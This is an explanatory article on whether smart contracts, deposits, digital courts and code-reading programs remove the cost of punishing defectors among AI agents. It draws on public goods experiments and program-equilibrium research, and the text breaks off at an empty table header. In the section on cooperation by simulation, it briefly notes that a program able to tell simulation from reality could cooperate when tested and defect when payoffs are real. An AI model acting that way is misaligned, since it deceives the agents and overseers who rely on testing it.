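# Does programmable enforcement remove the puzzle of costly punishment for AI agents?

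## Why is it a puzzle that anyone pays to punish?

Costly punishment means giving up something of one's own to make a wrongdoer worse off. Economists and evolutionary biologists study it because it supports cooperation among unrelated people who may never meet again, and because it is hard to explain by self-interest or natural selection. The whole group gains when a cheat reforms, but the punisher alone bears the loss. The same problem arises among artificial agents, which are programs that trade, negotiate or share work on behalf of their owners. Unlike most people, these agents can leave the penalty to code, for instance by locking up money that a program takes from them if they break an agreement. This is a form of programmable enforcement, in which code carries out penalties, payments or permissions without a fresh decision to punish. Whether that removes the puzzle depends on what exactly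 the puzzle is, which is clearest in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### The public goods game

Four agents each hold 10 units of money. Each decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to put its 10 units into a common pot or keep them. The organiser of the game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and pays it out equally to all four agents, whether or not they contributed. If all four contribute, the pot of 40 grows to 64 and each agent gets back 16, a gain of 6. If one agent keeps its money, the pot of 30 grows to 48 and each agent receives 12. The three contributors then gain 2 each, while the agent that kept its money gains 12. That agent has defected, which here means taking the benefit of others' cooperation without contributing. In other settings, defecting means breaking an agreement.

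| Contributors | Share paid to each agent | Gain of a contributor | Gain of a defector | Total gain of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 6 | – | 24 |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | −2 | 8 | 12 |
| 1 | 4 | −6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

In every row, a contributor who switches to defecting gains 6. Each unit an agent contributes becomes 1.6 units, and the agent gets back a quarter of that, or 0.4. Contributing 10 therefore returns 4, a loss of 6, whatever the others do. Yet the same contribution raises the group's total gain by 6. Four agents that care only about their own payoff all defect and gain nothing, although they would have gained 24 units in total if all had contributed. This conflict between individual and group gain exists whenever the multiplier is larger than 1 and smaller than the number of players.

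### Punishers, and those who leave it to them

In a second stage, each agent sees what everyone did and may pay 1 unit to take 4 units from a defector. This is called peer punishment. Suppose that, of four agents A, B, C and D, only D defects. If the other three all punish D, its gain falls from 12 to 0, below the 6 it would have had from contributing, and A, B and C keep 1 each.

C can do better by not punishing D. A and B alone still take 8 from D and leave it with 4, which is enough to make contributing the better choice next time. C keeps 2, while A and B each keep 1, and if D starts contributing, C collects the full 6 along with everyone else. C is a second-order free rider, an agent that cooperates but leaves the cost of punishing defectors to others. A and B face the same comparison, and each would rather be in C's position. If B also doesn't punish, A's fine alone leaves D with 8,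 and D has no reason to change.

Punishing can sometimes benefit the punisher. Suppose that D will meet the same three agents again and that A's fine decides whether D contributes. A spends 1 unit and gains 4 in every later round in which D contributes. Over a long relationship, A gains more than it spends, though it would still prefer that B or C impose the fine. The puzzle is greatest when the parties will not meet again.

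In evolutionary game theory, strategies that earn more spread through a population because others imitate or inherit them, rather than because agents calculate their payoffs. As long as some defectors remain, agents like A, who punish, earn slightly less than agents like C. The punishers therefore dwindle, and then nothing stops the defectors from spreading. Salahshour (2020), in *The evolution of punishing institutions*, describes this two-step collapse and concludes that punishment, being costly, runs into the same problem it was supposed to solve. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, make the same point in economic terms, describing the sanctioning system as itself a public good, as open to exploitation as a forest or an oil field.

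One possible solution is for A to pay another unit to fine C for not punishing D. But B, who punished D but not C, would then end up with more than A, so someone would have to pay to fine B. Each new rule against shirking raises the same problem, because someone has to enforce it and some agents will leave that to others.

Peer punishment has a further weakness when everyone contributes. Perc (2012) notes in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* that nobody can then tell a second-order free rider from a punisher. A and C both put in 10 and gain 6, and C's unwillingness to punish shows only when someone defects. Until then, players like C are at no disadvantage, and their numbers can grow by chance until too few punishers remain to deter anyone.

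### What people do in the laboratory

People both punish and contribute, although this reasoning predicts that selfish players would do neither. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, the economists Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play the four-player game. Each player had 20 tokens, and each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. This setup doubles the stakes of the example above and allows partial contributions. The *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2000, and it became the standard reference on the subject.

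Each student played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, in an order that varied between sessions. In the "stranger" sessions, a computer reshuffled the 24 participants into new groups every round. In the "partner" sessions, the same four people stayed together for all ten. In the rounds with punishment, each student saw what the other three had contributed and could assign up to ten points to each of them. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings for the round. Assigning one point cost the punisher 1 token, five points cost 9, and ten cost 30.

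The standard prediction for both versions is zero. Nobody should punish in the last round, because it costs money and there is no future behaviour left to influence. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody should contribute in the last round either, and the same argument then applies to the round before it, and so on back to the first. The students' average contributions, out of 20 tokens, looked like this:

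| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, final round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, final round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the final round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the partners contributed everything they had, while 53 percent of the same students contributed nothing in the final round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced punishment and dropped as soon as they withdrew it. The students also punished partners more heavily the less they gave. A partner who gave 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took away about two thirds of that partner's earnings for the round.

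Fehr and Gächter took steps to rule out the investment motive. The screens listed the other three contributions in random order, so nobody could track one person from round to round. They also checked the stranger sessions with a separate test in which no two students met twice. The partner results are weaker evidence of selfless punishment, because a student who punished a group member could benefit if that member behaved better later. Students saw individual contributions in the rounds with punishment, but only the group's total in the rounds without it. This difference is unlikely to explain the gap in contributions, because two additional sessions with fuller information and no punishment produced the same low contributions.

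Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger. They argued that free riding provokes strong negative emotions in those who cooperate, and that a threat to punish is believable when it comes from someone known to get angry. In 2002 they reported further experiments on the behaviour, which they called altruistic punishment, the name still used today. Cooperation again flourished where players could punish and broke down where they could not, and they again attributed the punishment to negative emotions towards defectors.

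Anger explains why a person pays to punish, but not how the disposition to do so survives in competition with people who feel less anger and keep their money. Punishment is expensive. Chen and colleagues point out that average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment than in the rounds without, although one may hope that cooperation becomes cheaper to maintain once it is established. A program built to maximise its own payoff has no anger to motivate it, so it acts like the selfish player in the standard prediction and does not punish unless its designer gives it some other reason to.

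### Paying in advance

Societies often pay for punishment in advance, through taxes for a police force or fees for a warden. Theorists call this pool punishment, in which agents pay into a fund or institution that penalises defectors. Suppose each of the four agents can pay 1 unit into such a fund before the round starts. If all four pay and all four contribute to the pot, each ends with 5 instead of 6, because the fund costs the same whether or not anyone defects. An agent that contributes to the pot but does not pay into the fund keeps 6. This second-order free rider is ahead in every round, whereas under peer punishment it was ahead only in rounds with a defector.

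In exchange, a punishment fund records who has paid, even in a round in which nobody defects, so it can fine those who have not. The mathematician Karl Sigmund and colleagues compared pool punishment with peer punishment in a 2010 model. According to Perc, pool punishers can prevail over peer punishers in that model if the pool also punishes second-order free riders. Sigmund's group also observed that the first experiment on punishment in public goods games, which Toshio Yamagishi published in 1986, had used a pool.

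Perc asked when such a fund can stay solvent. His simulated players sit on a grid, play in overlapping groups of five with their neighbours, and tend to copy neighbours who earn more. Each follows one of three strategies. Punishers contribute to the public good and pay a fee β into the fund, cooperators contribute but skip the fee, and defectors do neither. The fund fines each defector γ and each cooperator a fraction δ of γ, on the view that skipping the fee is the lesser offence.

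Punishers and cooperators contribute the same and receive the same share of the pot. They differ only in that a punisher loses β and a cooperator loses δγ. Punishers therefore do better exactly when

δγ > β,

that is, when the fine for not paying exceeds the fee. The simulations matched this condition with striking precision. With a fee of 1 and a half-size fine for cooperators, the threshold for γ is 2. At 1.99 the cooperators drove out the punishers; at 2.01 the punishers drove out the cooperators. After a hundred steps, each of which gave every player one chance on average to copy a neighbour, the two populations still looked alike. In the four-agent game, likewise, a fund that charges 1 unit has to take more than 1 unit from those who do not pay.

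The fund's balance is

Σ = βρ<sub>P</sub> − γ(δρ<sub>C</sub> + ρ<sub>D</sub>),

where the three ρ stand for the shares of punishers, cooperators and defectors in the population. Perc counts the pool as sustainable if Σ is zero or more. The formula contains a harsh assumption, namely that a fine of γ costs the pool γ to impose and brings in no revenue. Even so, a pool without second-order free riders can bear a surprising number of defectors. Since δ is at most 1, punishers survive only if γ is greater than β, and then the account balances only if punishers outnumber defectors; up to about half of the population may defect. Cooperators are another matter. In these simulations punishers and cooperators never settled down together, so wherever cooperators survived, the punishers had died out and no one paid into the pool. Hence Perc's conclusion that second-order free riders endanger punishment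 more than defectors do.

In Perc's model, removing the cooperators who don't pay for punishment was necessary but not always enough. When fines were small and the multiplier was low, defectors could overload the pool. The simulation then kept fining them at a deficit, which Perc compares to an institution that survives on loans or lobbying. He also acknowledges that the all-or-nothing switch between punishers and cooperators results from a simplification, since the pool fines everyone unconditionally, and that payers and non-payers coexist in reality. The comparison between fine and fee is the more reliable part of the result.

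Salahshour reached a similar conclusion in a model without the grid, where players meet in random groups of nine. Cooperators can pay into a pool that divides its resources between fining defectors and fining cooperators who did not pay. Punishment died out when too little went to fining non-payers. It also died out when nearly everything did, because defectors then had little to fear. At divisions in between, cooperators who punished took over if the public good was productive enough. If it was not, defectors who paid into their own pool to fine cooperators took over. The runs that varied the division also assumed that each unit paid into a pool bought five units of punishment, so the result assumes that punishers give up much less than they take from those they punish.

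Some solutions do not involve fining the non-payers. Perc mentions coordination among punishers and games that players may decline to join. Chen and colleagues shared the work in a model that randomly selects some cooperators to punish and splits the whole cost of the fines among them. On a grid, defection remained widespread if nobody punished. It also remained widespread if every cooperator always punished, because the cost became ruinous wherever defectors were numerous. When each cooperator punished with a probability of one half, the defectors disappeared. In a population without neighbourhoods, the rule helped less, and cooperation lasted only if enough players cooperated at the start. When Chen and colleagues fixed the roles on the grid, so that each player was permanently either a punisher or a plain cooperator, the defectors won again. The scheme works because the model assumes that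 no cooperator can refuse its turn. Among selfish players, someone would have to enforce that rule.

### Three costs of punishing

The costs of punishment arise at different times, and code may not affect them all equally. The cost of carrying out a penalty arises only when there is someone to punish, like the unit that A spends on fining D, or the 30 tokens that a student in Zurich paid for ten points. Agents also have to pay to maintain the means to punish, even when no one defects. For example, each agent pays a unit into the fund before it knows whether anyone will defect. A pool spares A from having to act against D, but everyone has to pay into it regularly.

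Punishers also risk retaliation. If D can pay 1 unit to take 4 from A in return, A's gain from the round falls from 1 to −3. Fehr and Gächter kept this risk small by telling students how many points they had received in total but never from whom. In Perc's model, defectors cannot retaliate against the pool. Outside such settings, the risk is serious. Salahshour cites ample evidence that people and animals also punish cooperators, and notes that in many models where punishment and cooperation had evolved together, adding defectors who punish cooperators undid that result.

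### Enforcement on a blockchain

Code that enforces agreements usually runs on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement and that has no single owner. The computers add transactions in batches called blocks. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves money by fixed rules. An agent that sends money to the contract can get it back only as those rules allow.

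In the four-agent game, each agent might send the contract a deposit, also called a bond, before the round begins. If D defects, the contract keeps D's deposit after the round and returns those of A, B and C. No agent has to decide whether to punish D. If the deposit is larger than the 6 units D would gain by defecting, D has no reason to defect, as long as the contract receives a correct report of what D did.

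A smart contract does nothing unless computers run it. On many blockchains, validators do this work. They are participants who propose new blocks or vote on them. Validators are themselves agents who might cheat, so they too must lock up a deposit, called a stake, before taking part. Slashing is the automatic confiscation of some or all of that stake after provable misconduct. A typical offence is voting for two conflicting blocks at the same place in the record. Every vote carries the validator's digital signature, so the two votes together prove the offence. Any participant can submit them, and the software then deducts the penalty from the stake.

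## How could code remove the cost of punishing?

When A fines D in the four-agent game, A spends its unit after D has defected, when A would do better to keep it. With a deposit, D accepts its own penalty before the round starts, while it still hopes that the others will contribute, and nobody has to decide anything after the round. Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, argues that this eliminates the credibility problem of punishment entirely. In older models of repeated dealings, the punisher must find it worthwhile to carry out the threat, and the other side can work out whether it will. A smart contract takes the money whether or not anyone gains from it.

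The group also saves the resources that punishment normally uses up. When A pays 1 unit to take 4 from D, all 5 units disappear, whereas the contract can pass a forfeited deposit on to others. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, splits confiscated stakes equally between a treasury and an insurance pool.

Code is also useful for agents that courts cannot easily reach. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that nobody can sue a program, and that a program that breaches an agreement risks little beyond being switched off. Its owner may risk more, if anyone can find the owner. The paper proposes that a smart contract serve as agreement, escrow agent and court at once. One agent pays for a computation in advance, and the contract holds the money until the other agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work. According to *Tempting the Agent* (2026), a standard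 proposed in February 2026 for the Ethereum blockchain applies a similar arrangement to jobs in general, with an evaluator deciding whether to pay the provider or refund the client. Such escrow can protect both sides. In the version described in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the client cannot withhold payment once the provider has proved completion, and the provider cannot collect without that proof.

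In *Smart contracts vs incomplete contracts*, Vatiero disputes enthusiasts' claim that a blockchain is the cheapest substitute for costly legal enforcement. But he grants that smart contracts differ in kind from a reputation system, because a bad reputation punishes a breach afterwards, whereas nobody can breach a smart contract. That is true of a payment already in escrow, but not of a deposit that backs a promise to do something outside the blockchain. D can still defect and lose the deposit, so the deposit has to be large enough that D would lose more than it gained by defecting.

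### How large must the deposit be?

In the four-agent game, any deposit above the 6 units gained by defecting deters if the contract catches every defector. If it catches a defector only with probability p, a defector loses p times the deposit on average, so the condition becomes

deposit > 6/p.

At p = 0.9 the deposit must exceed 6.67, and at p = 0.5 it must exceed 12.

A contract can also convict an agent that did contribute. Let q be the probability of such a false conviction. An honest agent then loses q times the deposit on average, and defecting raises the expected loss only by the difference between p and q. The deposit deters if (p − q) × deposit is greater than 6, that is, if

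deposit > 6/(p − q).

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the threshold is 7.5. At that level, false convictions cost an honest agent 0.75 per round on average, an eighth of its gain from cooperation. They also force every agent to lock up more money.

The contract could share each forfeited deposit among the other three agents. If all four are honest, each then receives 0.75 per round on average, which offsets its own average loss. An agent can still come out behind in a given round, but the group as a whole loses nothing. Sharing the deposits doesn't weaken deterrence, because A's share of the others' forfeits is the same whether or not A defects. But A now gains when the others are convicted, which is a problem if A is also a witness.

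Qazi, who works at the investment firm Volt Capital, derives a more general form of the condition for networks where independent providers supply data storage, wireless coverage or similar services. Each provider passes or fails an audit. Qazi divides the gain from each way of cheating, in each circumstance the provider may face, by the resulting increase in the probability of failing the audit. The penalty must be at least as large as the largest of these ratios, which Qazi calls the deterrence ratio. The rule is related to the economist Gary Becker's condition for deterring crime, which compares the gain from an offence with the penalty and the chance of getting caught.

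The most profitable form of cheating does not always determine the deposit. Suppose that an agent in the four-agent game can also cheat in a subtler way that gains only 2 but is caught with probability 0.2. With q still at 0.1, the deposit must exceed 2/(0.2 − 0.1) = 20, and an honest agent now loses 2 units per round on average. The contract cannot reserve the heavy penalty for the subtle offence, because it registers only that an agent has failed.

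If a cheat is no more likely to fail an audit than an honest agent, no deposit, however large, deters cheating, because a larger penalty raises the honest agent's expected loss at least as much. Qazi proves this for audits that only pass or fail an agent, and notes that richer evidence could do better. Very large penalties can also push agents into precautions that lower their chance of failing the audit without improving the service.

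Repeated business reduces the deposit needed. If an agent that fails an audit also loses future work worth 3 units, the contract has to take only 4.5 units instead of 7.5. A reputation ladder has this effect in Qazi's model. A provider that fails an audit drops to a probationary tier with lower rewards and has to pass several audits to climb back.

### A deposit in place of a future

The prospect of future business deters cheating only while more rounds remain. If players know which round is the last, they have no such reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. This is the standard prediction for Fehr and Gächter's games. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a scheme in which every player can pay a small sum to a neutral intermediary after each round. The intermediary returns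 the total at the end of the game to everyone except the first player to deviate.

Suppose that our four agents play ten rounds, that each pays in 0.7 per round, and that they value later money as much as money now. Before the last round, each has deposited 6.3 with the intermediary. An agent that contributes in that round gains 6, pays its last 0.7 and gets back 7, for a total of 12.3. An agent that defects gains 12, skips the last payment and gets nothing back. Contributing is slightly better, so cooperation doesn't unravel backward from the last round. In earlier rounds, a defector also loses later gains, because the others stop contributing for good.

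Players pay these sums voluntarily, because paying is in each player's own interest at every stage, given what the others will do. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that, if players are patient enough and the game is long enough, deposits can sustain any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player more than its worst equilibrium of the single round. (An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone.) Players who prefer money now to money later can still afford the scheme. They count later payments as smaller costs, so the whole series costs them less than a fixed amount in today's terms, however long the game lasts, while the sum at stake keeps growing. For a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two or three rounds can be enough.

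All the commitment in this scheme comes from the intermediary. It has to hold the deposits, follow a refund rule fixed in advance and stay solvent, which is easy because it never returns more to a player than that player paid in. A smart contract could do all of this. The intermediary also has to observe what everyone did, which is harder for a program with access only to the blockchain.

### The digital court

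Matsushima and Noda (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Blockchain Enforcement*, propose a "digital court", a smart contract that gets its information from the parties themselves.

1. The parties agree outside the blockchain on what each will do, and each sends the contract a deposit.
2. They act, also outside the blockchain, and show one another what they have done.
3. Each party tells the contract, for every member of the group, whether that member kept the agreement.
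4. The contract holds a separate trial for each member. It ignores the defendant's own vote, and if a majority of the others vote to convict, it takes a fine slightly larger than the most the defendant could have gained by reneging.
5. It returns the rest of each deposit.

The court addresses a familiar weakness of ordinary law. Matsushima and Noda observe that if a victim is unwilling to pay for a lawsuit, the threat to sue is empty. This is the same puzzle of costly punishment, with legal fees in place of A's one unit.

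Voting to convict D costs A almost nothing, but A also gains nothing from voting truthfully. The simplest version of the court therefore takes a small sum from every voter if the votes in a trial differ. If A expects everyone else to tell the truth, A does best to tell the truth as well. The same is true of D, because claiming to be innocent would lose it money without changing the verdict. Honest voting is then an equilibrium, but so is unanimous lying, because an agent that expects everyone else to lie does best to lie too. No schedule of payments can fix this while all the voters care only about money, because whatever D did is already in the past when they vote, and each voter faces the same payments whether D is guilty or innocent.

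Matsushima and Noda break the tie by assuming that each party has a small chance of being honest, meaning that lying bothers it, and a small chance of being adversarial, meaning that it likes to lie. Votes can now range from 0 for innocent to 1 for guilty, and the charge for disagreement grows with the square of the distance between votes. When these charges are small, honest voters vote the truth and adversarial voters vote the opposite. The selfish majority want to match one another but don't care where on the scale, so even a few voters with fixed opinions determine what they choose. If 3 percent of agents are honest and 1 percent adversarial, selfish voters choose 0.75 for a guilty defendant and 0.25 for an innocent one. The contract counts every vote above one half as a vote to convict. With three agents judging D, a wrong verdict requires at least two of them to be adversarial, which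 happens about three times in ten thousand.

If adversarial agents outnumber honest ones, the selfish voters follow the adversarial agents, and the court usually convicts the innocent and acquits the guilty. In more elaborate versions, each party submits several votes at once in every trial, and heavier penalties for disagreement make even adversarial agents vote honestly, but these versions require larger deposits. For people, Matsushima and Noda can cite experiments in which some subjects preferred honesty even when it left them worse off. An AI agent would have to get such a preference from its training or its designer, and the other parties would have to believe that honest agents outnumber adversarial ones.

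The result also assumes that every party can verify who reneged, has the cash for a deposit, and votes without a side deal with the others. It further assumes that the contract burns the fines, putting the money beyond anyone's use. If the contract paid D's fine of just over 6 units to A, B and C, each of them would gain about 2 units by convicting D, whether or not D was guilty. A court of this kind therefore cannot safely pay fines to the agents who judge, though it could send the money to a fund in which they have no share.

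### Conditional commitments

An agent can avoid needing witnesses by putting the contribution itself in escrow and letting code decide whether to make it. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) studies players who commit to a rule instead of an action. The rule, called a reaction function, states what the player will do for each thing the others might do. An outcome can occur only if it is consistent with everyone's rule. The paper assumes that players judge a set of rules by the consistent outcome they like best, and that having no consistent outcome is worse than any of the alternatives.

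In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so two selfish players who choose actions end up with 1 each. If they choose rules instead, each has four options. The table shows how each rule fares against a player committed to matching the other's action.

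| Rule played against a matcher | Consistent outcomes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Match the other | Both cooperate, or both defect | 2 in the better outcome |
| Always cooperate | Both cooperate | 2 |
| Always defect | Both defect | 1 |
| Do the opposite | None | No outcome |

A player facing a matcher can do no better than match, so two matchers are in equilibrium and both cooperate. No other pair of rules supports cooperation. If one player always cooperates, for instance, the other gains by defecting and collecting 3. In a repeated game, players can get the same result by threatening to stop cooperating after a defection. Here the threat works in a single encounter because each rule takes effect before either action does. A matcher loses nothing by carrying out the threat, since it would choose to defect against a defector anyway. This is close to program equilibrium, in which programs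 condition their behaviour on one another's code, but these rules refer only to actions.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend that each player in a public goods game match the average contribution of the others, rounded down. If all four agents in our game commit to this rule, contributions of 10 each are consistent with it. If D commits to 0 instead, the other three cannot stay at 10, because the average each of them faces is 6.67, which rounds down to 6. When they contribute 6, the rounded average falls to 4, then to 2, 1 and 0 as they keep adjusting. A coordinating contract can run through these steps before it moves any money, so D gains nothing and the others lose nothing. The contract then returns the unused deposits.

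Gudmundsson and Hougaard also simulated a four-player game with the same return of 0.4 per unit contributed. Each of 100 runs began with 500 rules that never contributed. The simulation repeatedly replaced the worst performers with slightly altered copies of the best, and the surviving rules came close to the recommended one for cases where the other players contributed a lot. This is encouraging evidence about which commitments would spread among agents that all use the system. But every simulated player was already bound by a rule, so the runs don't show whether agents would accept being bound.

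The power to commit doesn't favour good outcomes. With four or more players, every outcome, including one that everybody dislikes, has some set of rules that can support it. This works by choosing rules that are consistent with no other outcome, even after any one player changes its rule. The paper calls this construction highly artificial and prefers "safe" rules, which never leave a player with less than it could guarantee itself by acting alone. Matching is safe in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a matcher never gets less than 1.

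### What happens to the three costs

Code removes nearly all of the cost of carrying out a penalty, leaving only the blockchain transaction fee. Matsushima and Noda put only the punishment on the blockchain, partly to save on such fees. In a digital court, the fee could revive the old problem on a small scale, with each agent leaving the others to vote. The remedy is to treat silence as disagreement and set the penalty for it higher than the fee.

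Agents still pay to maintain the means to punish, but in a different form. An agent that pays 1 unit into a punishment pool loses it, whereas an honest agent usually gets its deposit back and loses only what the money could have earned elsewhere. Qazi counts that loss as a charge in every period. At 5 percent interest a year, locking up 7.5 units for a week costs less than a hundredth of a unit. False convictions cost far more, at 0.75 per round in the example. The agents also have to pay for the contract to be written and for the computers that run it, and an agent with many agreements at once needs a deposit for each.

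D can still retaliate, although it can't hurt the contract that carries out the punishment. On a public blockchain, D may be able to see which accounts voted against it, and it can then take revenge on their owners in a later dealing that the contract doesn't cover.

The contract can be written to start only after every agent has sent its deposit. This prevents second-order free riding within the scheme, because nobody can take part without backing the penalty. An agent can avoid the expense only by staying out altogether.

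### What the argument takes for granted

If agents have locked enough money in an accurate, unalterable contract, defecting is unprofitable and nobody has to sacrifice anything to punish it. This result depends on eight premises.

1. Agents join. A contract can take money only from those who have sent it some. In *CoopEval* (2026), a test of cooperation among AI agents, a payment contract takes effect only if every player accepts it, so a single refusal leaves all of them without one.
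2. Someone funds the enforcers and chooses them well. Validators, auditors and evaluators need pay, and a badly chosen evaluator can hand an escrowed payment to the wrong party.
3. The contract finds out who defected. For anything outside the blockchain it needs an oracle, a source that reports what happened there. Qazi notes that two working networks, Filecoin for storage and Helium for wireless coverage, have suffered substantial attacks by providers that faked their location or bought their own services to collect rewards.
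4. The terms describe the right conduct. As *Proof-Carrying Contracts* acknowledges, enforcement cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing. Vatiero adds that circumstances change, and that a contract designed to keep courts out also keeps out a judge who could sensibly fill a gap. The problem may grow when agents draft the terms themselves, as they do in the experiments of *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026).
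5. Agents cannot undo the terms with other contracts. If a side contract pays D 8 units for defecting, the gain rises from 6 to 14, and a deposit of 7.5 no longer deters.
6. The code works. A bug can release a defector's deposit or seize an honest agent's, and the parties cannot correct a contract that nobody has the power to change.
7. Validators run the contract faithfully. They decide which transactions enter the record, including the ones that report a defection, and someone may pay them to leave those out.
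8. Everyone accepts the contract's authority. Vatiero points out that participants in a blockchain can vote to change its rules, and that the record can split in two if some of them refuse to follow. A penalty may then stand in one version and not in the other.

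## Can agents bind themselves by showing their code?

Deposits and escrow need a contract to hold the money and a report to release it, but programs that can read one another may need neither. If A's program reads D's program and finds that it will defect, A's program can withhold cooperation before D gains anything. This arrangement is called a code commitment. An agent makes the commitment credible by letting others verify the program that will act, which works only if the program it shows is the one that runs.

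### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the standard version of the idea in 2004. Each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. The program receives the other program's source code and then cooperates or defects. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by switching programs while the other player's program stayed the same.

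In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, mutual cooperation earned each player 2, mutual defection 1, and defecting alone 3. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate. If one player submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1 instead of 2. Like Gudmundsson and Hougaard's matchers, the program loses nothing by carrying out its threat.

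Tennenholtz proved a much more general result with programs of this kind. They can support any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing independently, provided that each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*).

A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will defect if the other program contains a single extra space. Two teams that write the same rule in slightly different words will therefore have programs that always defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this program CliqueBot and expect a population of such programs to split into warring cliques. A list of approved programs would help a little, but someone would have to judge every program in advance. *Similarity-based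 cooperative equilibrium* (2022) relaxes the exact-match requirement by letting players base their choice on how similar the two programs are.

### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program could find out what its opponent will do by running it. But if A's program starts by running D's, and D's program starts by running A's, neither finishes. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as its logical system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

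It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet, since mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, settles the matter. The theorem is that if a logical system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S itself.

1. Let S be the statement that the two FairBots cooperate with each other.
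2. If S has a proof, then each half of S has one too, so each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
3. Each FairBot's code then makes it cooperate, so S is true. The logical system can work this out from the two programs, which means that it can prove "if S is provable, then S", or □S → S in symbols.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S. Both searches succeed, and both FairBots cooperate.

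The proof depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so FairBots in different programming languages can cooperate. A real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that limits proof length and still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

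FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so earns 2 where it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against unconditional cooperators. Perc's pool similarly fines cooperators who do not pay for punishment, but the pool pays to impose its fines, whereas PrudentBot earns an extra unit by defecting.

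### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way to keep programs that simulate each other from running forever. His program immediately cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

When two copies of this program meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so the chain has exactly n runs with probability

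(1 − ε)<sup>n−1</sup> × ε,

and its average length is 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and only about 5 percent of chains are longer than 60. The last run cooperates, and every earlier one copies it, so both programs cooperate. A player who switches to always defecting earns 3 with probability 0.05 and 1 the rest of the time. That is 1.1 on average, well below 2.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. His program does the same in a single encounter, using simulated rounds instead of past ones. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that his program and the proof-based programs cooperate with each other.

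Simulation has a practical advantage because it requires only that the other program can run, not that anyone can prove theorems about it. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out that it may take a long time. Simulation also assumes that a program cannot tell a simulation from the real game. A program that could tell would cooperate in every simulation and defect when the payoff was real.

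Simulation is harder to use in larger groups. In a four-agent game, each program that does not stop at once has to simulate three others, and each of those may simulate three more. If a program stops at once with probability ε, each run starts 3 × (1 − ε) new ones on average, so the process is certain to end only if ε is at least two thirds, which is far too high for a credible threat. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, does not always help. If A's program simulates B and B defects, B may have defected first or may have been punishing C, and A cannot tell which of them to punish.

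Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If there are none, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs every program on shortened versions of the sequence, so the simulations stop sooner, and uses the results to reconstruct a whole history of play. Simulation can then support practically everything that Tennenholtz's exact copies could, including some outcomes that are out of reach without shared randomness.

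Code commitments have a further drawback in our public goods game, because A cannot withhold its contribution from D without also withholding it from B and C. If all four programs contribute only when everyone else will, one faulty program reduces every agent's gain to 0, even though the other three could still have gained 2 each by contributing.

### Language models that read each other's programs

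Programmers have struggled to put these ideas into practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. In the paper's own game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose instead of code. A language model interprets the strategies and carries out their conditions, so the players have to trust the model.

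Language models can also read and write programs themselves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand strategic code by asking them whether each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. To make sure the models were not relying on revealing names such as "TitForTat", they repeated the test with the class names replaced, and again with every name scrambled. GPT-4.1 and the two models below it in this table were told to reason step by step, while o4-mini does so by design.

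| Model | Original code | Class names replaced | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
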